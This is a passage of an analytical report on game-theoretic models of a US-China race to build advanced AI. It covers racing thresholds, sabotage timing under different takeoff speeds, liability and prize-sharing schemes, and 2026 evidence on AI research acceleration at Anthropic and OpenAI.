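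Leaders might still behave as if hours mattered. Before 1914, they disregarded evidence from several recent wars that defenders were getting stronger. Governments have no past contest over advanced AI from which to learn whether a short lead is decisive, so an exaggerated belief in the value of being first would be even harder to correct. In 1967, American analysts tried to correct such a belief by assuring Israel that it would win even if it didn't strike first, but Israel attacked within two weeks.

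Meir's need for American support restrained her, but the United States and China would be less restrained in this way because neither depends on a stronger protector. Both still need partners. The most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and the machines that make them come from the Netherlands, so the United States could lose their cooperation if it were openly aggressive. In 1914 France kept its troops ten kilometers behind the frontier, partly to show Britain that Germany was the aggressor, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*. A smaller country that has its own AI project or hosts American data centers would have more reason to behave as Meir did.

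But this kind of restraint depends on other countries knowing who struck first. Nobody could have mistaken Israel's air strikes in 1967 for an accident, whereas a government that secretly corrupted a rival's training data might keep its allies' support because they never found out.

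## Models of the race to deploy first

A government might rush to deploy a powerful AI system because it expects a rival to deploy one first, even if nobody threatens its AI project. If rushing raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt both countries, both have a reason to slow down. Researchers have modeled this race several times since late 2024, and they disagree about whether the shared danger would slow the countries down. Much of the disagreement is about what a country achieves by holding back while its rival continues.

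### When both sides can afford to be careful

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose once between careful development and fast development that neglects safety. Exactly one will develop AGI. The winner gets *A* and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is careful, its chance of winning is *x*, which is less than half. If either develops quickly, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war or an AI system that nobody controls.

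When its rival is careful, a country gains by speeding up if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the value of a better chance of winning. When it exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both speed up, although they would be better off if both were careful. When *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game, where each wants to make the same choice it expects the other to make.

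Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, so that the left side is 2.4. A country's average payoffs are then:

| | Shared danger *c* = 1 | Shared danger *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| Only this country speeds up | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Only the rival speeds up | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Both speed up | 5 | 2 |

With the smaller danger, a country always does better to speed up, but with the larger one it does better to be careful as long as its rival is. If the rival speeds up, being careful is never worthwhile, however large *c* is, because the country loses *c* either way. The two countries may therefore still race even when both greatly fear a race.

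Greater danger does reduce the trust a country needs. Under these payoffs, a country should be careful if it thinks the chance of its rival being careful is above (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*, which is 60 percent when *c* is 4 and 20 percent when *c* is 12.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call this situation a "trust dilemma" in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would be decisive enough to race for should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous, since it could provoke a war, produce a system that escapes control, or give a few people unchecked power at home. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. Their text implies that a state gets 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone, but their table swaps these two payoffs by mistake, which would make holding back the better choice whatever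 the rival does. With the payoffs in the right order, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could support an agreement even if they were far from perfect. This conclusion depends on how much worse it is for a state to race alone than for both states to hold back. If the payoff from racing alone were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

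Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and both countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. Both agree to be careful, and if either speeds up, both develop quickly from then on. This threat can sustain an agreement that would fail in a single round. In the example with *c* at 1, suppose that in each round before AGI a country earns 1 if both are careful, 0.8 if both are fast, and 1.5 if it speeds up alone. By their formula, the agreement holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 37 percent.

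An agreement that is stable while AGI seems distant could break down as AGI approaches. If both countries knew in advance which round would be the last, the agreement would fail from the start. Neither could punish cheating in the last round, so both would cheat then. They would then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first round. The threat of punishment also requires each country to notice when the other speeds up.

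### The suicide region

Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion by modeling a later stage of the race, when either side could deploy AGI. The side that deploys first invests *I*. With probability *P*, the system is safe and that side wins a prize *V*. Otherwise, there is a catastrophe and each side loses *D*. In the simplest version, the other side wins nothing.

Value of deploying first = *PV* − (1 − *P*)*D* − *I*

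Value of letting the rival deploy first = −(1 − *P*)*D*

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − *P*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a government compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* exceeds what can be called the racing threshold:

Racing threshold = *I* / *P*

A government that compared deployment with a world in which nobody deployed would want a much larger prize:

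Break-even threshold = (*I* + (1 − *P*)*D*) / *P*

If *I* is 1, *P* is 0.8 and *D* is 20, the racing threshold is 1.25 and the break-even threshold is 6.25. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region." If the prize is 4, deploying first is worth −1.8 and letting the rival deploy first is worth −4, so each government rushes to deploy even though it expects to end up worse off than if neither had deployed.

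A worse catastrophe makes this region larger. If *D* rises to 100, the racing threshold stays at 1.25 but the break-even threshold rises to 26.25. Tan's Proposition 3 states this result with a sign error, because it subtracts the break-even threshold from the racing threshold instead of the reverse.

An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same argument in plain language. It argues that each government treats the risk of extinction as fixed because everyone shares that risk but only the winner gains supremacy.

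A government that considers itself the safer developer has an extra reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system would be safe with probability *P*<sub>self</sub> and its rival's with a lower probability, *P*<sub>rival</sub>, the racing threshold becomes

(*I* − *D*(*P*<sub>self</sub> − *P*<sub>rival</sub>)) / *P*<sub>self</sub>

Suppose the government puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80 percent and its rival's at 75. With *D* at 20, the threshold is zero, so the government would deploy even if the prize were worthless, to keep a slightly more dangerous system from coming first. The catastrophe no longer cancels out, and a larger *D* now gives the government more reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. Two rivals can easily each believe they are the safer one, although at most one is right.

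Tan also uses the model to argue that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would not stop the race. If it only convinced both sides that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, the racing threshold would stay the same, or would drop for a government that trusted its own system more. But a warning shot could also make both sides less confident that AI would be safe. If *P* fell from 0.8 to 0.4 for both, the racing threshold would double to 2.5, still far below a break-even threshold of 32.5.

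### Whether the catastrophe really cancels out

Tan's contrast between AI and nuclear weapons depends on the assumption that the rival is certain to deploy if the government waits. In Tan's nuclear case, a state that does not strike first stays safe, so its threshold for striking is the break-even threshold, which rises with the damage a war would do. But that case describes a calm standoff. A nuclear state that was sure of being attacked would not expect to be safe if it waited, as Schelling explains in his work on surprise attack.

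The following calculation extends Tan's model to a rival that might hold back. Suppose that if the government waits, its rival deploys with probability *q*, and otherwise nobody deploys. Waiting then costs *q*(1 − *P*)*D* on average, and deploying is better when

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *P*)*D*) / *P*

| Chance that the rival deploys | Threshold when *D* is 20 | Threshold when *D* is 100 |
|---|---|---|
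| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 13.75 |
| 0% | 6.25 | 26.25 |

The catastrophe cancels out completely only in the top row. Even a 10 percent chance that the rival will hold back triples the threshold when *D* is 100. A large enough catastrophe can therefore deter a government that thinks its rival might hold back.

The rival is making the same calculation, so *q* depends on what each side expects of the other. With a prize of 4 and *D* at 20, a government should wait if it thinks its rival is less than 45 percent likely to deploy. Both governments therefore wait if they expect restraint and rush if they expect a rush. Under this extension, the suicide region is a coordination game much like the one that Abraham and colleagues describe.

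A 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, arrives at nearly the same boundary from the other direction. It answers the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. A country that loses the race cannot retaliate, so in Ash's view deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. The post replies that two countries can sustain a pause whenever

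Chance of doom > value of winning / (value of winning + cost of doom)

By this formula, the required chance of doom is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Apart from the investment cost, the formula is Tan's break-even threshold rearranged. Tan uses the threshold to identify a region where rivals rush to ruin, while the post uses it to identify one where they could agree to stop. A reader objected that some leaders may value winning enormously, since superintelligence might let them live far longer, and that this would raise the required chance of doom.

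Tan justifies assuming that the rival will deploy by distinguishing the model from that of Abraham and colleagues, in which countries can still choose whether to race. In Tan's model, the opponent accelerates by default. This assumption may fit the last weeks before deployment, particularly if neither side can see what the other is doing. It is less convincing for years of development, during which governments can signal, inspect and change course.

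Public statements give only weak evidence about *q*. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call to pace the most advanced work. In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington to support international work on the tools needed for pacing. Such statements are easy to make, and they give an American official no evidence about Beijing.

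An example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows that a modest drop in the perceived chance of a rival's success might be enough to stop a state from racing. In the example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States does not, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. It would hold back if it put China's chance below 10 percent, so an agreement would have to cut that estimate by half.

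The extension also understates the value of waiting, because it assigns no benefit to a delay in which neither side deploys. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, though with diminishing returns. If a given amount of time yields an 80 percent chance of safe AI, doubling it yields 96 percent. With *D* at 20, that increase lowers the break-even threshold from 6.25 to about 1.9, leaving very little of the suicide region.

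### Sharing the prize and making the deployer pay

Tan proposes to change the payoffs directly, since voluntary pauses leave them as they are. One method is to promise the loser a share, *S*, of the prize. The racing threshold then becomes

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*P*)

Each percentage point the winner shares with the loser narrows the gap between winning and losing by two points, because the winner gives up one and the loser gains one. With an even split, neither side would gain anything by going first.

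In the example with *D* at 20, a share of 25 percent raises the racing threshold from 1.25 to 2.5. A share of 40 percent raises it to 6.25, which was the break-even threshold before sharing. But sharing leaves the winner with less of the prize, so the break-even threshold also rises, to about 10.4. The two thresholds meet at 11.25, when the share is four ninths, or about 44 percent.

Tan gets the same figure by a different route, asking when rivals would wait as long as a planner who cared about both countries equally. The planner counts the catastrophe twice, so it would deploy only if the prize were above (*I* + 2(1 − *P*)*D*)/*P*, which is also 11.25. The share that makes rivals wait for this is

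*S*\* = (1 − *P*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *P*)*D*)

In the example, the required share is 4/9. The two routes agree because winning and losing are both worth zero where the winner's thresholds meet, so their sum is also zero. The required share grows with the danger, *D*, but stays below half, and is about 49 percent when *D* is 100.

Tan suggests a "windfall clause," which would require the winner to redistribute its gains from AGI. This faces the commitment problem that Fearon described, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could stop sharing. A rival that foresaw this would value a promise of 44 percent at much less than that. A promise to share is more believable when the winner's lead is valuable but not decisive, but then the loser probably keeps part of the prize anyway.

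The other method is liability. If the side that deploys must pay an extra amount, *L*, when its system proves unsafe, this cost falls on it alone and doesn't cancel out. The racing threshold becomes (*I* + (1 − *P*)*L*)/*P*. *L* must be 2*D*, or 40 in the example, to raise the threshold to the planner's 11.25. A smaller liability of 10 would still raise it to 3.75.

Nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit the money in advance, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and lose it if they deploy a system without independent safety certification. Tan concedes that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of such a catastrophe, and thinks the rule is better suited to severe accidents that people would survive.

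Tan's deposit might not need to be that large. In Tan's formula, the developer pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20 percent chance in the example. Under the escrow scheme, the developer would lose the deposit for any uncertified deployment, even if nothing went wrong. Losing 8 for certain deters as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 40. For real global ruin, even the smaller deposit would be more than a developer could pay.

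Liability also needs somebody to enforce it. The US government could require deposits from American companies, but no higher authority can enforce such a rule on both the United States and China. If just one country imposed it, only that country's companies would have a reason to slow down.

### What decides between racing and restraint

In the models described so far, a country that holds back alone doesn't reduce the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Each of two states either races or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. Pausing slows a state down, but it can still win. If it does, it has no risk of losing control of its system, compared with a 15 percent risk for a state that wins by racing.

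Suppose the two states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. With the lower of the two levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot, their formulas give a state that pauses an 18 percent chance of beating one that races. Because a paused winner is safe, pausing alone reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12. The best choice then depends on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely:

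- If it is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each should do whatever it expects the other to do.
- Above 8.9 times, each should pause even if the other races.

The last of these outcomes cannot occur in Tan's basic model or in the single-round RAND model, and it results entirely from that three-point reduction in risk. The thresholds also fall when losing is less bad, to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning. If the loser gets nothing, doubling the uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe the uncertainty as being about whether and when superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one side always wins, and the uncertainty only makes speed matter less.

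The word "moratorium" in the paper's subtitle is somewhat misleading, since one state still builds superintelligence when both pause. In the model, pausing means developing carefully with no risk, which is optimistic. If careful development carried a 5 percent risk, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2.0, with the speed advantage of racing reduced to match.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving toward restraint because they increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls, and government actions such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. These are weak evidence of how a government weighs catastrophe against geopolitical victory, which is the quantity that matters in the model.

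Fudenberg and Koh give a holdout even more influence over the danger. In their model, two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed fraction, *g*, of the maximum speed. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate *β*. If the disaster rate, *λ*, is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, the results are:

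- *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*): racing is stable and permanent restraint is not.
- *λ* between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*: either can be stable.
- *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α*: restraint is stable and permanent racing is not.

With *α* at 60 percent a year, *β* at 40 percent and *g* at one half, the dividing lines are disaster rates of 10 and 30 percent a year. Above 30 percent, the leading firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. The most advanced system sets the level of risk, so a leader that waits for safety research makes both firms safer until the rival catches up. This is an exception to Tan's claim that a shared catastrophe does not deter.

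In Fudenberg and Koh's model, nobody ever wins the race. A firm that falls behind loses profits but can recover them later, whereas a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage expects no chance to recover. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, which seems more plausible the less decisive AI turns out to be.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone always lowers its security by this measure, so both countries cut safety work to the minimum. The measure leaves out catastrophe because the paper treats defeat as an immediate risk and loss of control as a later one. The result therefore follows almost directly from how the paper defines security.

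Root's sabotage games leave room for cooperation only when they include shared dangers. Repetition alone evidently doesn't favor restraint. It makes competition worse in Root's games, and it can support an agreement in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues only because careful development has a high enough payoff between rounds.

| Model | What the loser gets | Does holding back alone reduce the danger? | Outcome |
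|---|---|---|---|
| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | Less security | Not counted | Racing |
| Tan | Nothing, unless the winner shares | No | Racing, once the prize exceeds *I*/*P* |
| Abraham and colleagues, single round | A smaller prize | No | Racing if the danger is small, otherwise either |
| Roussel and colleagues | Nothing, or a smaller prize | Slightly | Racing, either, or restraint, as the danger grows |
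| Fudenberg and Koh | Lower profits, with a chance to catch up | Yes, if the leader does it | Racing, either, or restraint, as the danger grows |

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, so that a cheater builds a lead before its rival can respond. Suppose the firms in the example above discount future profits at 25 percent a year. If the disaster rate is 20 percent a year, restraint can survive a delay of about three and a half years between developing a capability and revealing it. If the disaster rate is 12 percent, restraint can survive a delay of only about eight months. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms that would each stop if and only if the other did. When they cannot monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will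 give up.

Tan is less sure that openness helps. Reliable monitoring would calm both sides while AGI was still far off, because each could see that the other was not about to deploy. When AGI was close, monitoring could show a follower that the leader was about to succeed, and the follower might then rush out an unsafe system of its own. In the extended model, monitoring would lower *q* for years and then suddenly raise it.

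## How fast and uncertain AI progress affects the decision to strike

A follower that learns its rival is close to success can act on the warning only if enough time remains. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and nobody knows how long it would last. If it took several years, the follower could investigate, negotiate and, if all else failed, attack, but if it took only a few days, the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage before the follower's cabinet had met.

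### Whether there is time to respond

A threat of sabotage has to satisfy a timing condition. The clock starts at a trigger, meaning an event that the follower has said it won't tolerate, such as the start of automated AI research. The follower can carry out its threat only if

Time to detect the trigger + time to decide + time to act < time from the trigger to decisive capability

Suppose an ordinary follower needs 51 days to respond: 30 to detect the trigger, 14 to decide and 7 to carry out the sabotage. A better-prepared follower, with spies in the project, hidden access to its network and orders approved in advance, might need only 14 days in total.

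| | Three-week takeoff | Eighteen-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Time available** | 21 days | 548 days |
| **Ordinary response (51 days)** | 30 days too late | 497 days to spare |
| **Prepared response (14 days)** | 7 days to spare | 534 days to spare |

In the longer takeoff, even the ordinary follower could respond ten times in a row. It could start by warning the leader or carrying out a minor act of sabotage, then see whether the leader stopped. In the shorter takeoff, only the prepared follower could respond, and it is faster partly because it leaves itself less time to check whether the warning it received is true.

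During the war with Iran, US forces planned to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst had used a chatbot to assess the cargo and that officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation.

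David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days to weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, this would take months to years. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes some economic models that fit their range, in which automated research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. All of these figures are forecasts, since no one has yet observed a takeoff.

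Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that if automated research turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, states could agree on earlier red lines with wider safety margins. In the three-week case, the ordinary follower would have to start responding at least 30 days before automated research began. A short takeoff therefore moves the attack earlier, before the leader has done what the follower fears and when the evidence that it will do so is weakest.

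Suppose that only one in five projects that look a month away from automated research would start it on time. Four out of five early attacks would then hit a project that was about to stall. A follower might attack anyway, because in the earlier example, where sabotage costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, attacking is worthwhile if the chance that the project would start on time is above 10 percent.

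Inspections could reduce the guesswork in enforcing an early red line. For example, if both countries had agreed not to connect AI research agents to their largest data centers, the follower would be responding to a broken agreement instead of a forecast. But an earlier line is likely to forbid more ordinary commercial work, which makes it harder to persuade the leader to accept it.

A very slow takeoff weakens the motive to attack because the follower has time to catch up, as the RAND study of preventive attack noted.

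### Waiting for better evidence

A government deciding whether to attack won't know how long takeoff will last, or whether a given project will reach it. This uncertainty is a reason to wait, because the evidence should improve, but also a reason to hurry, because the chance to attack may not come again.

Suppose a follower sees a 40 percent chance that the leader's project will prove decisive. The follower would lose 100 if that happened and 30 if it attacked, and an attack would always work. If it had to choose between attacking now and never attacking, it would attack, since 30 is less than the expected loss of 40. But if it will know in six months whether the project is succeeding, and can still attack then, waiting reduces its expected loss to 12, because there is a 60 percent chance that the project fails and the follower never has to attack.

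Suppose the leader might finish before the follower learns anything. If a successful project has a 50 percent chance of finishing that early, the follower's expected loss from waiting is 26, which is better than attacking now. If the chance is 80 percent, the expected loss from waiting rises to about 34, and attacking now is better. Let *g* be the chance that the project will prove decisive, *H* the follower's loss if it does, *C* the follower's loss from attacking, and *m* the chance that a decisive project finishes before the follower can respond.

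Attacking now is better than waiting when *m* > *C*(1 − *g*) / (*g*(*H* − *C*))

| Cost of attack | Attack now if the chance of missing the window exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 38% |
| 30 | 64% |
| 50 | Never |

A follower gains the most from waiting when an attack would greatly lower its own payoff, because waiting may let it avoid the whole loss, and gains little when the loss would be small. For example, a follower might see an 80 percent chance of an eighteen-month takeoff and a 20 percent chance of a three-week one. If it could not respond within three weeks, and sabotage would lower its payoff by 10, it should attack immediately, even though it expected to have plenty of time.

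The ability to respond quickly can therefore calm a crisis as well as worsen it. If the same follower needed only 14 days to respond, it could wait, because it would still be in time under either takeoff. It might still act on a false report, but it would no longer have to act before there was anything to report.

The value of waiting also depends on how much a government can learn in the meantime. In the example with an attack cost of 30, suppose the follower will receive a report in six months that is right 80 percent of the time. Waiting for the report and attacking only if it is alarming costs about 21 on average, still less than the 30 for attacking now. If the report is right only 60 percent of the time, a reassuring one would still leave a 31 percent chance that the project was decisive, which is high enough for the follower to attack. Since it would attack either way, it might as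 well do so now.

Jason Ross Arnold, another critic of MAIM, argues that states will have trouble seeing how far a rival's AI development has advanced, and that a sudden jump in capability could catch them off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could plausibly lead to early or mistaken escalation, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM, which recommends inspections to reduce the danger.

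A follower would worry about hidden progress under any policy, but only a government that has threatened to sabotage certain projects has to decide whether each suspicious project is one of them. MAIM therefore needs better intelligence than a policy of restraint would, and needs it from the start, before anyone has agreed to inspections.

### Whether faster and more visible progress would be safer

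In a collection written with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone." Governments would be unsure what their rivals could do, intended to do and would tolerate. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while knowing little about each other. She concludes that faster development could be safer, as long as the main governments could watch it happen.

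Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, because a government could use it to estimate how a rival would interpret a blockade or whether sanctions would set off a wider conflict. If rival governments relied on similar simulations, they might at least agree about which moves were dangerous. She recognizes that these systems could make errors and that governments might trust them too much.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger. Competing companies have already cut corners. He writes that by 2025 they were giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a finished model back for many months. He accepts that better testing methods explain some of the change. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if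 their competitors do.

Brundage thinks the usual reasons for expecting leaders to avoid preemptive war are weaker with AI. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop their ideas about deterrence, talk to each other's militaries and build trust through small agreements. But the balance of power in AI could change within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information.

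Simple arithmetic helps show where they disagree. Suppose each month of the ambiguous period carries a 1 percent chance of a mistaken attack. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one is 91 percent. If faster development shortened the period to two years and nothing else changed, the chance would fall to 21 percent, which supports Kreps. But if the rush raised the monthly chance to 5 percent, the two-year total would be 71 percent, and at 10 percent a month it would be 92 percent, slightly worse than 20 slow years. Developing ten times faster lowers the total risk only if the monthly risk rises less than about tenfold.

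Kreps's proposal also combines greater visibility with faster progress, which affect the timing condition differently. A follower would detect a trigger sooner but have less time left to respond. If better visibility cut detection from 30 days to 3, the ordinary follower could respond in 24 days, still three days too slow for a three-week takeoff. Visible progress would reassure a follower more reliably if it were also slow.

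In 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, the long period that Kreps wants to shorten will already be short, and governments have perhaps a year or two to arrange the visibility her argument requires. She suggests tracking chips and energy use, which would reveal the size of a project but little about its purpose. She also concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that doesn't.

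### What the 2026 evidence implies about warning time

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of how fast a leading AI developer is progressing. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

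According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's estimate of the current pace of AI progress is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

Suppose that a leader is two years of work, at the old pace, away from a decisive capability.

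| Pace compared with before | Time until decisive capability |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 24 months |
| 1.1 | 22 months |
| 1.4 | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 13 months |
| 2.9 | 8 months |

A follower that needed 51 days to respond would have time at any of these speeds if the pace stayed constant. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

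Compounding progress would remove most of the warning time near the end. Suppose the pace is now twice the old one and doubles again after every six months' worth of progress, measured at the old pace. The same two years of work would then take about five and a half months, and the second half only 34 days. A follower that began a 51-day response at the halfway point would be too late.

A follower might not recognize the halfway point. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Suppose the follower in the compounding example can study only models that the leader finished three months ago. At the halfway point, it would see a project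 with 21 of its 24 months of work still to do. If it assumed a steady doubled pace and allowed for the three-month delay, it would expect to have seven and a half months left, when it had 34 days.

Anthropic also withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The missing material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which a follower would need in order to judge whether the acceleration was likely to compound. Anthropic's wish to keep this from competitors is understandable, but a foreign government must then steal the evidence or guess at it, and a frightened government may assume the worst.

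Even people with inside access disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. In Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the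 company's early-warning threshold.

Cotra reported in early November that Anthropic, in its filing to sell shares to the public, had written that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A follower that had made this threshold its trigger would have had to choose among several dates over about four months. It could at least have read the filings, which a government project would not have to make because it has no shareholders.

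Another reason MAIM's preferred trigger, fully automated research, may come too late is that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility. If it happens, much of the warning time will pass while human researchers are still involved, and a follower that waits until they no longer are could already be in the last 34 days of the example.

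In November Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. He proposed that companies use metrics like pretraining loss to set common limits, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In December Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. These disclosures provide the kind of visibility Kreps had in mind, although so far they are voluntary.

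The published numbers are hard to interpret. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggested that OpenAI had fixed two years of pretraining problems and was catching up all at once. If so, the faster rate should not last.

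Two broader indices of AI capability, however, stayed on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), which also reports that METR suspects models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Kaplan notes that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A defense ministry that relied only on the loss curve could conclude that it had far less time than it did.

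Other evidence gives less reason to expect the acceleration to compound. Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Such a change can raise the pace once without continuing to raise it.

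DeepMind's report and METR's estimate can both be right, since one company can speed up while another does not. But a follower that took DeepMind's report as typical would expect to have years to respond, while one that trusted Cotra's extrapolation would expect months at most. If the follower could not respond in time under the faster forecast, and would lose as little by sabotaging the leader as in the first row of the earlier table, a one-in-five chance that the forecast was right would be enough reason to attack.

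## How short leads and the spread of AI capabilities affect the incentives

A follower has less reason to attack a leader's AI project if it can soon match whatever the project produces. The leader's lead is the time the follower would need to catch up. The follower can shorten it through its own research, by stealing the leader's models, by using open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), or by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). If these methods keep every lead down to a few months, there will be no decisive shift in power, so the follower has little to prevent by attacking.

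Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney use this argument against MAIM. In Hendrycks and Khoja's summary, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. In a separate piece, Delaney argues, much as Mueller does, that Chinese leaders would see no reason to attack if they expected to copy or steal each American advance.

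In the earlier model of preventive war, sabotage that carried only small losses for the declining state was worthwhile only if that state otherwise expected its chance of winning to fall by at least 10 percentage points. A follower that expects to lose 5 points from a six-month lead should leave the project alone. But if it also sees a one-in-four chance that the lead will grow and it will lose 50 points, its expected loss is about 16 points. That justifies sabotage, but not a war in which each side loses 0.1 per period, for which the threshold was 27 points. The argument therefore holds only if followers are fairly confident that leads will stay short.

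### How large the gap is

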